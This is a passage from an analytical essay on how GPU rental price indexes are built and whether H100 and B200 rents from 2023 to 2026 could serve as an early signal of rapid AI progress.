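5. Publish. The index is the weighted average of the quotes. If fewer than five providers are left, the firm republishes the previous value.

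In symbols, with *q* for a quote and *w* for its weight,

index = Σ(w × q) / Σw

The cap on weights can change the index substantially. Suppose one marketplace lists 60 machines at $2.00 an hour and four neoclouds list ten each at $3.00. A simple average of the 100 quotes is $2.40, but limiting the marketplace to a quarter of the weight raises the index to $2.75.

Publishers can standardise prices either by discarding those that don't match their specification or by adjusting them. CF Benchmarks discards term contracts and interruptible capacity, but it keeps quotes from different regions without correcting for location. To correct for location, a publisher that estimated European machines cost 10% more than American ones would divide European prices by 1.1. Adjusting preserves more data, but the result is accurate only while the 10% estimate remains correct.

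### How the main publishers differ

Ornn's index is an average of completed rental prices that gives larger rentals more weight. Ornn and the exchange operator ICE describe it as the first index built "only from printed transactions", meaning recorded deals, in an announcement carried by the financial news service Mondo Visione. This method excludes advertised rates that nobody pays, but the average mostly reflects the biggest deals. If one tenant rents 1,000 hours at $2.50 and another rents 100 hours at $3.50, the average is $2.59.

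Silicon Data's main indexes cover rentals outside the hyperscalers, and it publishes a separate hyperscaler series. When it launched its H100 index in May 2025, Silicon Data (2025) said the index used 3.5 million price points and standardised many different H100 configurations. *A Price Index Could Clarify Opaque GPU Rental Costs for AI* reports that the data came from more than 30 sources and calls the result an average spot price. "Spot" here appears to mean on-demand, since Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* describes the H100 and B200 indexes as tracking on-demand prices.

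SemiAnalysis combines posted prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces into an index. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* limits each provider to one price an hour and gives hyperscalers more weight than the others. For the H100 only, the index also includes surveyed contract prices. For a separate index of one-year H100 contracts, SemiAnalysis polls neoclouds and their customers and checks their answers against actual deals. The firm helped arrange some of those deals, which lets it see private prices but also gives it a business interest in the market.

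S&P Global's Platts division, known for its oil prices, announced its own GPU rental price figures on 1 December 2026. 吳 (2026) reports in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* that they cover the H100, H200, B200 and B300 in the United States. For each chip, Platts publishes on-demand and interruptible prices, both in dollars per GPU-hour and in dollars per million output tokens, for a total of 16 daily figures. Platts calls them assessments, which in oil markets means prices that its specialists judge from bids, offers and deals. An assessment can therefore exist on a day with few transactions.

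| Publisher | Source of prices | Main choice in the method |
|---|---|---|
| Ornn | Completed rentals | Larger rentals count more |
| Silicon Data | On-demand prices from many platforms | Hyperscalers have their own series |
| SemiAnalysis | Posted prices, plus contract surveys for the H100 | Hyperscalers count more, and a cap limits jumps |
| Platts | Daily assessments of the US market | On-demand and interruptible prices stay separate |
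| CF Benchmarks (draft) | On-demand prices from 15 providers | No hyperscalers, and no provider above 25% |

### Four prices for one B200

Differences in rental type could explain the whole spread in the December readings. On 28 November 2026, Spheron charged $11.06 an hour for an on-demand B200 and $5.25 for an interruptible one. All four readings lie between these prices, and weighted averages with on-demand shares of 24%, 34%, 51% and 63% would reproduce them. This calculation is only an illustration, and rental type can't explain a gap between two indexes that both cover only on-demand rentals.

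Advertised prices are another candidate. For the H100 in mid-October, the median advertised rate was 29% above the transaction index, a gap nearly as large as the one between the December B200 readings. But EconoTimes warns against comparing the two figures directly. The advertised median came from 36 listings by 34 providers, so a small provider counted as much as a large one, while the transaction index gave more weight to bigger rentals.

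Some readings may also be older than others. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that Ornn's B200 index rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later, or about 13.5% a week. At that pace, a two-week-old price would be 22% too low. The weight an index gives to hyperscalers probably matters too, since extra weight raises the index whenever they charge more than neoclouds.

The indexes do agree on direction over longer periods. In April 2026, Ornn's index priced the B200 at $4.95 and SemiAnalysis's priced it at $3.68, also a gap of 35%. Every December reading was higher than both. The rise between the two months ranges from 34% to 142%, depending on which April and December readings are compared. The B200 clearly became more expensive, but the size of the increase is meaningful only within a single index.

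Even the direction of rental prices can be unclear over a few weeks. Ornn's index put the H100 at $3.28 on 7 September 2026. The transaction index quoted by EconoTimes was $2.74 on 16 October, up 4.6% over 30 days, which implies about $2.62 in mid-September. Either the price fell by a fifth in nine days or the two indexes were already about 25% apart. An observer who switched from the first index to the second in September would have recorded a sharp fall even if prices had barely changed.

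### The eightfold gap

In July 2026, the highest H100 price on public trackers was about eight times the lowest. The figures did not describe the same product. Published prices from other months give a rough idea of how much this matters:

| Difference between two H100 prices | Example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand or interruptible | $2.65 and $2.20 at Spheron, November 2026 | 1.20 |
| Advertised or transacted | $3.53 and $2.74, October 2026 | 1.29 |
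| An index with extra weight on hyperscalers, or typical on-demand rates | $3.34 and $2.75 at SemiAnalysis, second quarter of 2025 | 1.21 |
| An expensive or a cheap on-demand provider | $3.00 and $2.00 at SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 1.50 |

If all four differences acted in the same direction, they would multiply to a factor of 2.8. That is half of an eightfold gap on a log scale, since 2.8 × 2.8 is about 8.

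This estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. The $3.00 and $2.00 figures are the edges of the middle half of the market, whereas trackers often show the extremes. The composite index also includes neocloud prices, so it understates how much more hyperscalers charge. The interruptible discount can be much bigger than in the table, since an on-demand B200 at Spheron cost 2.1 times as much as an interruptible one. The estimate could still be too high because the categories overlap. For example, an expensive provider may also be one whose customers rarely pay the advertised rate. Differences between products could plausibly account for most of the eightfold gap, so the gap is poor evidence that nobody knows what an H100 costs.

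### Changes that an index misses or invents

An advertised price can stay the same while the price tenants pay changes. A provider that lists an H100 at $3.53 and accepts $2.74 gives a 22% discount. If demand rises and the provider cuts the discount to 10%, tenants pay $3.18, or 16% more, but the list price doesn't change. Early in a boom, an index of transaction prices should therefore rise before an index of advertised prices.

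Conversely, a change in the mix of providers can move an index when no price has changed. If nine neoclouds charge $6 and one hyperscaler charges $11, the average is $6.50. Adding three more hyperscalers at $11 raises the average by 16%, to $7.54. SemiAnalysis says it designs its averaging so that providers joining or leaving don't shift the level.

A transaction index can also rise because the cheap providers are full and new tenants have to rent from expensive ones. No provider has raised its price in this case either, but tenants are paying more, which matters to anyone watching for a takeoff. A method that removed every effect of changes in the mix of transactions would remove this increase too.

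Shortages are harder to measure. Table rows published by SemiAnalysis for the H100 cover the months when on-demand capacity ran out:

| Month | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | $2.83 | Sold out | $1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

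Between October and March, the midpoint of the price range for one-year contracts rose by 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite index fell by 1%. Anyone who followed only the composite would have missed one of the tightest markets on record.

When providers sell out without raising their prices, they ration chips by waiting list. A company willing to pay $5 an hour can't rent at the posted $2.80, and its $5 doesn't enter any average. A transaction index has the same problem, because a company on a waiting list has made no transaction. Observers can partly compensate by tracking the share of providers with chips available or the rates on new term contracts. In this case, both gave a warning that the composite did not.

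### Prices that a seller made up

Even a real transaction price may reveal little about demand. When Amazon still took bids for its idle machines, it published a changing price and gave machines to customers who had bid above it. Many people assumed that an auction set the price, so that it rose when customers competed and fell when machines sat idle.

Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues tested this assumption in *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (2013). Amazon did not disclose how it set the price, so they tried to infer the method from price histories. They calculated how often the price was at or below a given level for each machine type and region. When they expressed prices as a fraction of the on-demand rate, separate markets showed very similar patterns, which independent groups of customers would be unlikely to produce.

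"Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing" infers that most spot prices came from a hidden reserve price, the lowest amount Amazon would accept at that moment. An algorithm apparently moved the reserve price at random within a narrow band. As long as few customers wanted the machines, the reserve price was the market price, so its changes did not reflect demand. The paper's model of this process generated price histories consistent with the real ones.

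People outside Amazon made this inference about ordinary servers, at a time when few people rented accelerators. But any provider can set its interruptible prices by formula today. Customers paid Amazon's prices, so an index of completed transactions would have recorded the random movements. A large increase in demand would still have shown up in the index, because bids would have exceeded the reserve price.

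### Smoothing and safety limits

The rules that keep typing errors and one-off deals out of a price index can also delay or hide a real jump. The simplest kind of smoothing is a moving average. If a rental price doubles overnight, its 30-day average is up by only 10% after three days and 50% after fifteen. SemiAnalysis similarly blends each new H100 contract survey into its series gradually to avoid sudden steps.

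CF Benchmarks deliberately uses no smoothing, but its outlier rule could cause a bigger problem by keeping a widespread price rise out of the index. Suppose all 15 providers charge $2.74 and one raises its price by 40%, to $3.84. The increase exceeds the 33% limit, so the index excludes that provider until its price is within 30% of the median of the others, which is still $2.74. If ten more providers make the same increase one at a time, the index excludes them too. Only four providers are then left, which is below the minimum of five, so the firm republishes $2.74.

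The index would not have moved while nearly three quarters of the market became 40% more expensive. If the last four providers followed, there would be no median to compare prices with, and the written rules include no automatic way to recover. CF Benchmarks would have to use the expert judgement it reserves for extraordinary circumstances. If instead all 15 providers raised their prices by 30% in one hour and by another 30% in the next, every increase would be accepted and the index would record the full rise of 69%.

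Real providers start from different prices, so some would return sooner than in this example. The rulebook is also a draft, which the firm may still change. SemiAnalysis also rejects implausible jumps and carries the last accepted price forward for a limited time, but it does not publish the threshold for rejecting a jump. Such limits work well when one provider makes a mistake, but they work worst when many providers make the same large change, as they might in a takeoff. An observer would benefit from asking a publisher for its rejected prices, or at least the number rejected each day.

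### Comparing different chips

The average rent across all accelerators would rise as tenants moved to newer chips, even if no chip's price changed. If a market goes from 80% H100s at $2.65 and 20% B200s at $7.21 to half of each, the average rises from $3.56 to $4.93. Most publishers avoid this by giving each chip its own index. Comparing chips, or building one long series from several generations, still requires deciding how many H100s a B200 is worth.

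Some units of compute are based on the number of calculations a chip can perform. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes two. The exchange operator CME and Silicon Data define a standardised compute unit (SCU) as one H100 working for an hour in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Fixed coefficients convert hours on other chips into SCUs. The Chinese company DataCanvas uses the DCU, or "one degree of compute", which is 312 trillion FP16 calculations per second for an hour, the rated output of an A100.

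Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion such calculations per second and the B200 at about 2,250 trillion, so an hour is 3.17 DCU on an H100 and 7.21 DCU on a B200. At Spheron's on-demand prices in late November, one DCU cost $2.65 / 3.17 = $0.84 on an H100 and $11.06 / 7.21 = $1.53 on a B200.

The other answer uses the amount of text that a chip can produce:

dollars per million tokens = rent per hour / (tokens per second × 3,600 / 1,000,000)

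*The Architecture of the Future*, from the investment newsletter Temple 8, gives speeds of about 12,305 tokens per second for the B200 and 3,000 for the H100. At those speeds, a B200 produces 44.3 million tokens an hour and an H100 produces 10.8 million. At each chip's on-demand rental price, a million tokens cost $0.25 on either chip.

| At Spheron, late November 2026 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
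| On-demand, per DCU | $0.84 | $1.53 |
| On-demand, per million tokens | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Interruptible, per DCU | $0.69 | $0.73 |
| Interruptible, per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.12 |

The B200 is anywhere from 42% cheaper to 84% more expensive than the H100, depending on the pricing unit and the type of rental. Much of the difference between the units comes from the number format. Temple 8's figure for the B200 assumes FP4, a four-bit format that the H100's hardware doesn't support. The token figures are rough because output also depends on the model, the length of the questions and how quickly each user wants an answer.

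Calculation units are also imperfect because rated speeds come from datasheets, while chips in use wait for data from other chips, slow down when they overheat, and break. Li and colleagues measured part of this gap on a server with eight H100s, where a common operation for combining results across chips ran at 87% to 93% of ideal efficiency, depending on the amount of data. They also found that conversion factors calibrated on real workloads differed from those projected from datasheets by 10.5% for the H200, 31% for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 74% for AMD's MI300X. They are promoting their own unit and acknowledge that nobody can reproduce their calibrated values from published specifications, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. They also found at least five different definitions of "SCU" in public use, so two prices per SCU are not necessarily comparable.

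Prices per token have a more basic drawback for monitoring a takeoff. More efficient software can make AI output cheaper even while compute rents rise, so an observer who tracked only token prices could think compute had become abundant when renters were competing harder for chips.

Platts' token prices will depend on how it handles such improvements. If it holds the assumed number of tokens per hour constant, the token series is the GPU-hour series divided by a fixed number and adds no information. If it updates the number, the series mixes changes in rents with progress in software. The rent of a single model of chip avoids this mixture, because the hardware stays the same and the price is what tenants will pay to use it. But each chip is useful as a benchmark for only a limited time. An H100's rent can fall because tenants prefer newer chips, even while the value of AI work is rising,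 so an observer needs to follow at least two generations at once.

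## What prices did from 2023 to 2026, and whether they led AI progress

H100 rental prices peaked in 2023, fell for about two years and began to rise again in early 2026. AI models improved the whole time, so prices moved in the opposite direction to AI progress for most of the chip's life. That is a poor record for a measure of progress, but it may matter less for a takeoff alarm, which should not go off while progress is steady.

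Two H100 price series from SemiAnalysis cover the fall and the start of the recovery. The contract figures below are midpoints of the price range for the middle half of the market.

| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.98 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | $2.80 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.00 |
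| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | not published | $2.40 |

From late 2023 to October 2025, the composite fell by 57% and the contract rate by 43%. SemiAnalysis compared the contract rate's recovery in early 2026 to a scramble for the last seats on a flight, but the rate only returned to its level of two years before.

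### The peak of 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the H100 reached the market in March 2023. Renting an H100 cost about $4.70 an hour at first and later more than $8, according to *$2 H100s*, an essay by Cheah, who co-founded a company that runs open-weight models for customers. Start-ups were rushing to train their own models before their next fundraising round, and the wait for chips reached six months or more.

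The price gave no early warning of ChatGPT, since the rush came afterwards. The 2023 price reflected an expectation that many companies would keep training large models from scratch, which turned out to be wrong. By late 2024 most smaller companies had found it cheaper to adapt a free model such as Meta's Llama 3, and Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world still needed a large H100 cluster for training. Treating the 2023 price as a sign of takeoff would therefore have produced a false alarm. The rise from $4.70 to $8 was 70%, compared with 41% for the one-year contract between October 2025 and April 2026, so a simple threshold low enough to detect the second rise would also have detected the first.

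Sources disagree about when H100s cost $8 an hour. Cheah puts it in 2023, LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* in early 2024, and Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, in late 2024. The last date is hard to believe, because SemiAnalysis' composite had fallen by 41% by then. Sources also disagree about contract prices. Cheah recalls providers pushing commitments of three to five years at over $4 an hour in 2023, well above SemiAnalysis' range for one-year deals. The height of the peak is therefore uncertain, although the direction of prices after 2023 is clear.

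### Falling rents and better models

By the start of 2024, several providers were renting out H100s for about $2.85 an hour, and that August buyers at auction could get a small number of them for a few days or weeks at $1 to $2 an hour. Crosley reports that Silicon Data's index fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. Other chips also became cheaper. The B200 fell from about $3.20 in early 2025 to $2.80 later that year, according to TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*, which draws on the Financial Times. The A100 fell from an average of about $2.40 to about $1.65.

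Between the first quarter of 2024 and October 2025, the one-year rate for an H100 fell by 39% while AI got much better. At METR's doubling time of three months, the length of task that AI agents can complete grew about a hundredfold over those 20 months. Even at the older pace of seven months, it would have grown sevenfold. METR's trend had sped up in 2024, so any response in rents took well over a year.

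People were also using AI far more. The head of TSMC said in late 2025 that the number of tokens was "almost doubling every three months", according to the same TrendForce article that reported the falling rents. In China, daily token use rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to over 140 trillion in March 2026, according to government figures in TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*. That is a doubling roughly every two and a half months. But token counts overstate the growth in demand for chips, because each new generation of hardware produces many more tokens per hour.

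The obvious defence of the signal is that rents fell because supply grew even faster than demand. Between early 2024 and October 2025 the one-year rate fell by about 26% a year. If the supply of computing power tripled each year and demand had an elasticity of 1, then by the price equation the demand curve must have shifted by a factor of 3 × 0.74, or 2.2, each year. Demand for compute could plausibly have more than doubled every year while rents fell.

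A related defence, that the H100 was becoming obsolete, explains less of the price fall than it seems to. About three quarters of the fall in the one-year rate had happened by the fourth quarter of 2024, and the B200, the H100's intended replacement, only came out late that year. Tenants who signed contracts in 2024 knew that better chips were coming and may have bargained harder as a result, but they could not yet rent those chips instead.

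Anyone who reads rising rents as a sign of AI takeoff can use the supply defence to explain away any fall, by saying that supply grew faster than demand. The defence can be tested only by estimating supply separately and checking whether the implied growth in demand matches other evidence. The estimate of 2.2 above is not such a test, because it assumes that supply tripled.

Rents failed as a measure of AI progress in 2024 and 2025. Progress was fast, but rents did not rise. Investors had expected a great deal of progress and bought chips accordingly, which in Korinek and Suh's model leaves no excess return. Few people would now say that rents should have signaled a takeoff in those years, so they arguably passed as a takeoff alarm, although avoiding a false alarm is easier than detecting a real takeoff.

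### The turn in early 2026

The one-year rental rate for an H100 hardly moved between October 2025 and January 2026, then rose to about $2.08 in February and $2.35 in March. According to SemiAnalysis, most observers had expected the rate to fall as Blackwell chips spread. By March, customers could hardly find an H100, H200 or B200 on any terms, and they had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

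The turn also appears outside SemiAnalysis' survey. TrendForce reports that industry sources in China thought the 40% figure was too high but estimated that H100 rents had risen 20–30% since October. A machine with H200 chips that cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million yuan after more than a year of use.

Anthropic's revenue growth sped up in the same quarter. Its annualised revenue (roughly, the latest month's revenue times twelve) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about three months later. That is a factor of 2.8, compared with 1.8 a quarter at its previous pace of tenfold growth a year. Rents fell while revenue was growing at the previous pace and rose when growth became much faster, which is encouraging for using rents as a signal. But this is one episode at one company, and money that AI companies had just raised from investors was adding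 to demand at the same time.

Some customers began spending more on AI before the rental price rose. SemiAnalysis, which then had about 90 employees, was spending less than $100,000 a year on AI in November 2025. By the end of January its annual rate was $4 million, mainly because its staff had taken up Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, according to 张's *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*, a summary of an interview with Dylan Patel. The firm adopts new tools unusually early, so its spending probably rose before that of most customers. Spending by a few heavy users probably rose first, followed by contract rates and Anthropic's revenue together.

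An outsider would have learned this even later. SemiAnalysis had sold its contract data to clients since 2023, but it opened the one-year index to the public only around the end of March 2026, after most of the rise. Its composite index was flat throughout. Ornn's daily index put the B200 at just $2.31 an hour in early March, although SemiAnalysis was hearing of customers competing to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s at Amazon.

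In early 2026 the H100 contract rate started to climb at least a month before Ornn's B200 price did, which doesn't fit Tunguz's rule of thumb that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. The two prices are for different chips, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but SemiAnalysis gives a reason to expect contract prices to move first. Providers usually leave their on-demand price unchanged until their machines are nearly full or conspicuously empty. One-year contract prices react sooner because these contracts attract ordinary companies and the overflow from large buyers.

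Rental prices carried some information that stock investors had missed or rejected. While contract rates were rising, shares of neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius were near their lows for the previous six to twelve months, and investors still expected a glut.

### The B200 and model releases

Ornn's B200 price rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in the six weeks from early March 2026. Tunguz writes that every major model release since September 2025 "preceded or coincided with" a jump in the chip's price. If that pattern were dependable, it would be the most direct evidence that rental prices respond to capability.

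The claim is hard to check because Tunguz marks release dates on a price chart without defining a major release or a jump, or saying how soon after a release the jump must come. The six-week climb falls between the two releases his text names from this period, GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The B200 price was still $2.31 in early March, after the first release, and had roughly doubled by the second. OpenAI may have rented chips ahead of the GPT-5.5 launch, which would make the price a leading indicator. The chart is also consistent with a climb that had nothing to do with either model.

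The definition of a jump affects how impressive a perfect record is. Suppose a release counts as a hit if prices jump in at least one of the next four weeks, and suppose prices are unrelated to releases.

| What counts as a jump | Chance of a hit for one release | For both of two | For all of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any week in which the price rises (half of all weeks) | 94% | 88% | 52% |
| A rise among the top quarter of weeks | 68% | 47% | 2% |
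| A rise among the top tenth of weeks | 34% | 12% | 0.002% |

Under the loosest definition of a hit, all ten releases would score hits by luck about half the time. Under the strictest, ten hits would be overwhelming evidence, but two would not. The table treats each release separately, but when several labs release models within weeks of each other, their four-week windows overlap and one price jump can count as a hit for several releases. This makes a perfect record by luck more likely.

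Another problem is that the B200's price climbed so fast in the spring that a release on any date in that period would have appeared to cause a jump. A fair test would fix the list of releases and the window beforehand, then compare the price change after each release with the change after randomly chosen dates from the same months.

The right time window for the test is also unclear. 张 reports that when SemiAnalysis moved from one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus model to the next, its AI spending fell for about a week and then rose sharply. Dylan Patel explains that a newer model might need 25,000 tokens for a task that took the old one 100,000, so the same work gets cheaper at first. Then the staff notice that the new model can do things the old one couldn't. If most customers behave like this, a good release would lower demand for chips before raising it, and a test with a one-week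 window could get the sign of the effect wrong.

Tunguz explains the link by saying that GPT-5.5 can take in longer texts and so needs the extra memory of Blackwell chips. But customers can't rent a B200 and run GPT-5.5 on it, because only OpenAI and its partners have the model. The launch could affect the spot price only if OpenAI rented chips on the spot market, or outbid other tenants who then rented there instead. The largest labs mostly stay out of that market. Open-weight models offer a cleaner test, because anyone can rent a chip to run a new one the same day. SemiAnalysis lists two of them, GLM and Kimi K2.5, among the causes of the shortage in early 2026.

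The price gap between the B200 and the H200 also fits the theory poorly. It shrank to $0.28 by November 2025 as many new B200s came onto the market, even though each release in that period supposedly brought a jump. Any such jumps were too small or too brief to outweigh the new supply. After February the gap widened to $1.80.

Even the size of the spring climb is uncertain. According to Digital Citizen, a technology site, the B200 rented for slightly under $5 in January 2026 and $5.50 to $5.80 around the middle of the year. That rise is less than 20%, while Ornn's index more than doubled in six weeks. Digital Citizen's figures fit Tunguz's forecast that the B200 would settle above $5 for the summer, but they may come from a different part of the market.

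### From the May peak to December

Ornn's H100 price rose to $2.94 on 25 May 2026 and then fell 3% to 9%, according to LeoDex. It was $2.69 in early August and $3.28 by 7 September.

AI progress shows no matching pause. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $50 billion by the middle of the year, double the figure for March. The share of the company's research that AI did on its own reached 26% in August. This is the dated measure closest to what people fear in a takeoff, and H100 rental prices were falling for much of the time it was growing. The September price jump may have been a delayed response, or it may equally have had an unrelated cause, and one month's movement isn't enough to tell which.

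Prices for older chips also recovered, including the A100, whose spot price rose by 20% between March and September 2026. When tenants pay more even for a six-year-old chip, they are short of computing power in general, whereas a shortage of only the newest chips could just mean that tenants prefer them.

The shortage did not affect all chips, though. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices for three fixed groups of chips. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median on-demand price of the middle group, which includes the A100 and H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but much of that increase came from the addition of expensive chips, such as the B300, that were not yet for rent in October 2024.

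By early December 2026, published B200 prices ranged from $6.62 to $8.92, far above the spring, but market reports had turned gloomy. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in the preceding weeks. Parekh (2026) says in *AI*, a newsletter post of 30 November, that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips by 29%, from $15.50 to about $11 per GPU-hour, which is roughly the rate implied by Google's contract with SpaceX. Brokers also told The Information, in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that some start-ups may have committed to more servers than they could use. The 2024 decline started similarly, with companies subletting chips they had reserved in the 2023 rush.

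Growth in customers' spending on AI slowed sharply at about the same time, even though usage surged. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the slowdown to deep cuts in token prices, which plunged during 2026 while GPU rents rose. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model now did much of their work.

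If rents keep falling in 2027, that will be the second case of chips becoming cheaper to rent while AI use was heavy and growing. Together with the first quarter of 2026, it would suggest that rents track customer spending on AI, relative to the supply of chips, much more closely than they track AI use or capability. A takeoff in which AI quickly became both better and cheaper might then have little visible effect on rents.

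### How far rents are from an engineer's pay

The one-year rate rose from $1.70 to $2.40 an hour, less than 3% of the increase needed to reach $28.54, the hourly value of an H100 that could replace an engineer. The rise added about $6,100 to the cost of renting an H100 for a full year.

The rise looks larger when expressed as a percentage. The rate would have to grow almost 17-fold, or double about four times, to go from $1.70 to $28.54, and by April 2026 it had completed half of one doubling.

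A B200 does more work than an H100, so its benchmark is higher, and its December prices were further from that benchmark than from the H100's. The equivalent rent is about $65 an hour if a B200 counts as 2.3 H100s, based on rated calculations per second, or about $117 if it counts as 4.1, based on Temple 8's token speeds. The early December prices were between 6% and 14% of these figures.

Rents could stay low even if AI were close to replacing engineers, because plentiful chips would keep them down. A high rent is also weak evidence that AI is close. The H100's rent came nearest to the benchmark in 2023, when $8 an hour was 28% of it, but that year's models could do far less of an engineer's job than those of 2026.

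## Other reasons prices move: supply, credit and single products

The H100's rental price was high in 2023 partly because of a bottleneck in one step of its manufacture. An accelerator needs very fast memory right beside its processor, and TSMC joins the two using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the shortage was in CoWoS, not the chips themselves. The company could meet about 80% of its customers' needs, and he expected the shortage to ease within a year and a half.

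How much a 20% supply shortfall raises rents depends on the elasticity of demand for compute. If the elasticity is 1, rents rise by 25%. If it is 0.2, a plausible value for the short run, they triple. The packaging shortage alone could therefore account for anything from a small part of the 2023 peak to nearly all of it.

A packaging shortage does show up in the relative prices of chips. Nvidia's L40S, released in 2023, uses ordinary graphics memory and doesn't need CoWoS. If AI work in general becomes more valuable, tenants bid more for both the L40S and chips that need CoWoS, such as the H100. If packaging is the problem, the H100 becomes scarce first, and the L40S becomes more expensive only as tenants who can't get H100s rent it instead.

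### Memory prices

A shortage of memory coincided with the rise in rental prices in early 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some cloud companies then postponed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected a good enough return, so chips that should have reached the rental market did not.

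This matters because the same months provide the best evidence so far that rents respond to the value of AI work. The one-year H100 rate rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, while Anthropic's revenue growth sped up. If demand had not changed, the supply of chips would have had to fall by 28% to produce that rise at a demand elasticity of 1, which is far too much to blame on postponed clusters. At an elasticity of 0.2, a fall of only 6% would have been enough, which is believable. SemiAnalysis thinks demand mattered more, and describes customers taking up nearly all the spare capacity in January and February.

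AI demand also partly drove memory costs, since data centres were buying so much memory, so subtracting the effect of memory costs from rents would remove some of the signal. A shortage that began elsewhere, for example with a fire at a memory factory, would look different because phones and laptops would also become more expensive, and quotes for new servers would rise before rents did.

### Late deliveries

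In August 2024 Nvidia said it had changed the masks it uses to print Blackwell chips because too few of the chips worked. Volume deliveries slipped by some months. The one-year rental rate for the H100 still fell from $2.35 to $2.00 between the second and fourth quarters of that year. The delay should have supported the rate, since tenants had nothing newer to move to, but so many H100s were coming onto the market that it had little effect.

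A delay in chip shipments could matter a great deal in a tighter market. Parekh cites JPMorgan estimates that manufacturers shipped 10.1 million AI chips in 2025 and would ship 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. If the 5.8 million chips due in the first quarter of 2027 arrived three months late, the world would have 26.4 million chips instead of 32.2 million, counting only those shipped since the start of 2025. At a demand elasticity of 0.5, rents would be 49% higher than without the delay, then fall by a third when two quarters' worth of chips arrived together. Rents would boom and then crash, each for a few months, without any change in AI.

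Labs also return old chips to the rental market as newer ones arrive. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, which then offered them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate of $6.53. A lab may give up old chips because it needs less compute or because it has newer chips on the way. Telling which is true requires knowing the lab's total compute, which labs rarely publish.

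### The remote-access rule

US export controls had long stopped Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's best chips, but not from renting them abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed this route. According to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026), the rule applies to data centres in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Operators that rent a lot of compute to Chinese companies now need a US licence to buy advanced American chips, and have 90 days to obtain one.

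Ronit Jain, chief executive of the compute exchange Liquid Compute, said that Asian cloud companies with Chinese tenants had excess capacity and were trying to sell it to American customers. On his firm's index, the price of a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. A capacity increase of about 7% would be enough to cause this fall if the elasticity of demand were 1, or about 1.4% if it were 0.2.

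The timing only partly fits the rule. Parekh reports that the B300's price on Ornn's index began falling in mid-October, a month before the rule took effect, and was down 24% by late November. Some owners may have anticipated the rule, but it is at least as likely that other factors, including SpaceX's price cuts, had already started to push the price down.

Prices in different regions are more informative here than prices over time. By late November, a grey-market B300 server in Shenzhen cost up to $3.4 million. For comparison, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) derives an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per server from Malaysian and Indonesian trade figures, although that average includes ordinary servers. Compute was getting cheaper for Americans while the hardware was extremely expensive in China. A change in what AI can do would push prices in both markets in the same direction,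 because companies in both countries would want more compute.

A rule like this could hide a takeoff from anyone who watches only American rents. If AI work had become 7% more valuable that November, the extra Asian capacity could have cancelled the effect on those rents. Lifting the rule would make American rents jump even if AI's abilities hadn't changed.

### What lenders do to rents

Cloud companies buy most of their chips with borrowed money. Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* describes the loan that set the pattern. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in August 2023, reportedly 70 cents for each dollar of chips. By July 2026 lenders usually provided 70–80 cents, according to Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*. They thought financing had replaced chip production as one of the main obstacles to making compute widely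 available.

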